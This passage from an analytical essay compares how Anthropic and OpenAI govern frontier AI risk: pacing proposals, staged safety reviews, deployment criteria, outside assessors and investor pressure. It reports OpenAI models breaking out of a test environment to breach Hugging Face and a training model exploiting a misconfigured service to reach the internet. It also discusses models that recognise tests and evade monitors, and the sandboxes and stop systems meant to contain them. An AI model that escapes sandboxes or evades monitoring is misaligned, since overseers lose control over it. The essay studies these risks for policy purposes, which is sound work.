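Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete pause because AI could bring great benefits, authoritarian states might build it first, and he believes companies can build it safely. Here he is mostly weighing costs and benefits. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build AI safely, which sounds like a minimum standard that no benefit could override. He is not following maximin, because he accepts that the risk will never be zero and still wants to go ahead.

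Amodei also objects to treating AI as having a fixed chance of disaster, since careful developers can reduce that chance. This is a fair criticism of any table that treats the probabilities as given, including the one in the example. But developers still need a rule for deciding when the remaining risk is small enough.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or how Anthropic would find out if it weren't. The second objection is especially important when alignment difficulty is unknown, because a promise to stop after discovering that alignment has failed offers little protection if the tests don't detect the failure.

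The 14-day wait has a similar limitation. It gives researchers time to examine a model before the model helps to build a more powerful one, but two weeks are useful only if researchers can find faults that they missed during training. Amodei proposes that the law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company acting alone might reasonably choose a shorter wait than it would accept under a rule that also bound its rivals.

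### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI published a fuller account of its process on 18 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company relies on four layers of protection:

- training and testing for alignment;
- sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that restrict what a model can reach;
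- safeguards that block dangerous actions or requests;
- monitoring of the model's behaviour.

The risks differ by stage. During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without access to the live internet. Once employees start using a model, it may get access to the wider internet, company messages and internal code, so the company relies more on alignment, blocking and monitoring. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post, says that OpenAI expects releases to slow because it demands stronger evidence.

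Two failures help explain the design. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached another AI company, Hugging Face, which convinced OpenAI that sandboxes alone were not enough. On 20 September, a model in training used a badly configured network service to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system called Control Room, which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

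At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the protections together are sufficient. This again resembles a required standard, and it allows a strong layer to make up for a weak one. But a model that recognises tests and evades monitors would weaken two of the four layers at once. Safety would then depend mostly on the sandbox and the blocking safeguards, and a stop order would help only if somebody noticed the danger.

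OpenAI would eventually like to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, calls them an "aspirational north star". The company doubts it can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

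### Written criteria for deployment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, bars the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. At the higher "Critical" level, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

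OpenAI applied this rule to GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. That finding required stronger safeguards even though nobody had estimated how likely an attack was. In this respect the rule resembles a worst-case limit, because the model's capabilities alone triggered it. But the company must then decide whether its safeguards are good enough, which is hard without some idea of how likely they are to fail.

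OpenAI's criterion mentions risks but not benefits, so as written, even a very useful model has to meet the same standard as any other. Ziosi and colleagues describe two risk management traditions that help explain this omission. ISO 31000, a general standard, treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's goals and includes opportunities as well as harms. Safety standards such as ISO/IEC Guide 51 consider only the probability and severity of harm. The criterion is closer to the second tradition, although benefits could still influence what OpenAI's leaders accept as sufficient.

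According to The Decoder, OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This exception makes some sense, because delaying a release prevents less harm once a similar danger exists. But a second dangerous system can still add to the harm, and if every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

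RDM would let companies test these policies before an incident exposes their weaknesses. Ziosi and colleagues find that its suitability for frontier AI remains largely untested. OpenAI's staged process shares one feature with RDM, in that the company revised its plan after finding where it failed, but it found the failures through real breaches rather than simulations.

### Company discretion and outside limits

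The best argument for leaving release decisions to companies is that they have the most information. OpenAI's researchers could see that GPT-6.1 Astra was becoming both more persistent and less obedient, and a regulator would struggle to write a general rule for the right balance between persistence and obedience. Companies can also change a safeguard within days. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks AI companies should manage the safety risks themselves. CBS News reports that other opponents of a slowdown argue that restrictions on AI research could let China overtake the United States.

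Amodei adds that good practice can spread through competition. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about the Anthropic safety practices that attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. But he doesn't think anyone should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

The opposing argument is that a company gains from a release while other people bear much of the risk. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025), Newman, Raman and colleagues point out that food and drug companies can't be the sole judges of their products' safety. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the limits, with a margin of safety for uncertainty.

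Company rules can also change when they become inconvenient. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released a model under the third level in May 2025 without keeping the promise in its original form. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and that its current policy described, in general terms, the capabilities that would require the fourth level. A company should be able to improve its rules as it learns, but outsiders need a way to tell whether a change improves the rules or weakens them.

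Outside assessors are a partial solution. In November, OpenAI gave four organisations access to some of its internal models, training processes and staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and one of them must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee it hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the arrangement. Even full access would not let the assessors stop a release, which is why Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block training or deployment.

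### Competition and investors

Both companies say caution has set them back. Scripps News quotes Amodei on "costly delays" to Anthropic's launches. Six weeks is a long delay when, by his account, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it greatly reduces the hazard. Anthropic's decision to wait suggests that it expects the extra safety work to reduce the hazard greatly, or that it cares more about safety and its reputation than the labs in the model do.

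OpenAI says it paused training without knowing whether other labs were applying comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says OpenAI proposes common standards so that careful companies would not be at a competitive disadvantage. The standards would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety methods grew. OpenAI argues that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing.

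Of all these measures, that cap comes closest to a worst-case limit, because it would apply no matter how well a system did on alignment tests. It also resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive sandbox, because it would change as people learn more. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the cap. OpenAI's preferred metric, how well a model predicts text, is also hard to compare between labs.

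Investors may add to the pressure. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after raising $81 billion in a share offering. The timing doesn't reveal either company's motives. Some observers had already dismissed Amodei's September call for a slowdown as marketing for the offering, a view that Alberto mentions but does not endorse in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

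Investors have some reason to be cautious, since a serious accident could ruin the company, but they can't lose more than they invested, and the public's losses can be larger. Suppose that in the example the chance of hidden difficulty is 10%, the chance that safeguards suffice is 4%, and investors bear at most 100 points of any loss. Safeguards are then worth 55.2 points on average to the public, compared with 42 for deploying now. For investors, safeguards are worth 61.2 and deploying now 72. A company acting for its shareholders would therefore release the system without safeguards, even if it agreed with the public about every probability. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, which would narrow the gap between investors' interests and the public's, but courts can't recover more than a company and its insurers can pay.
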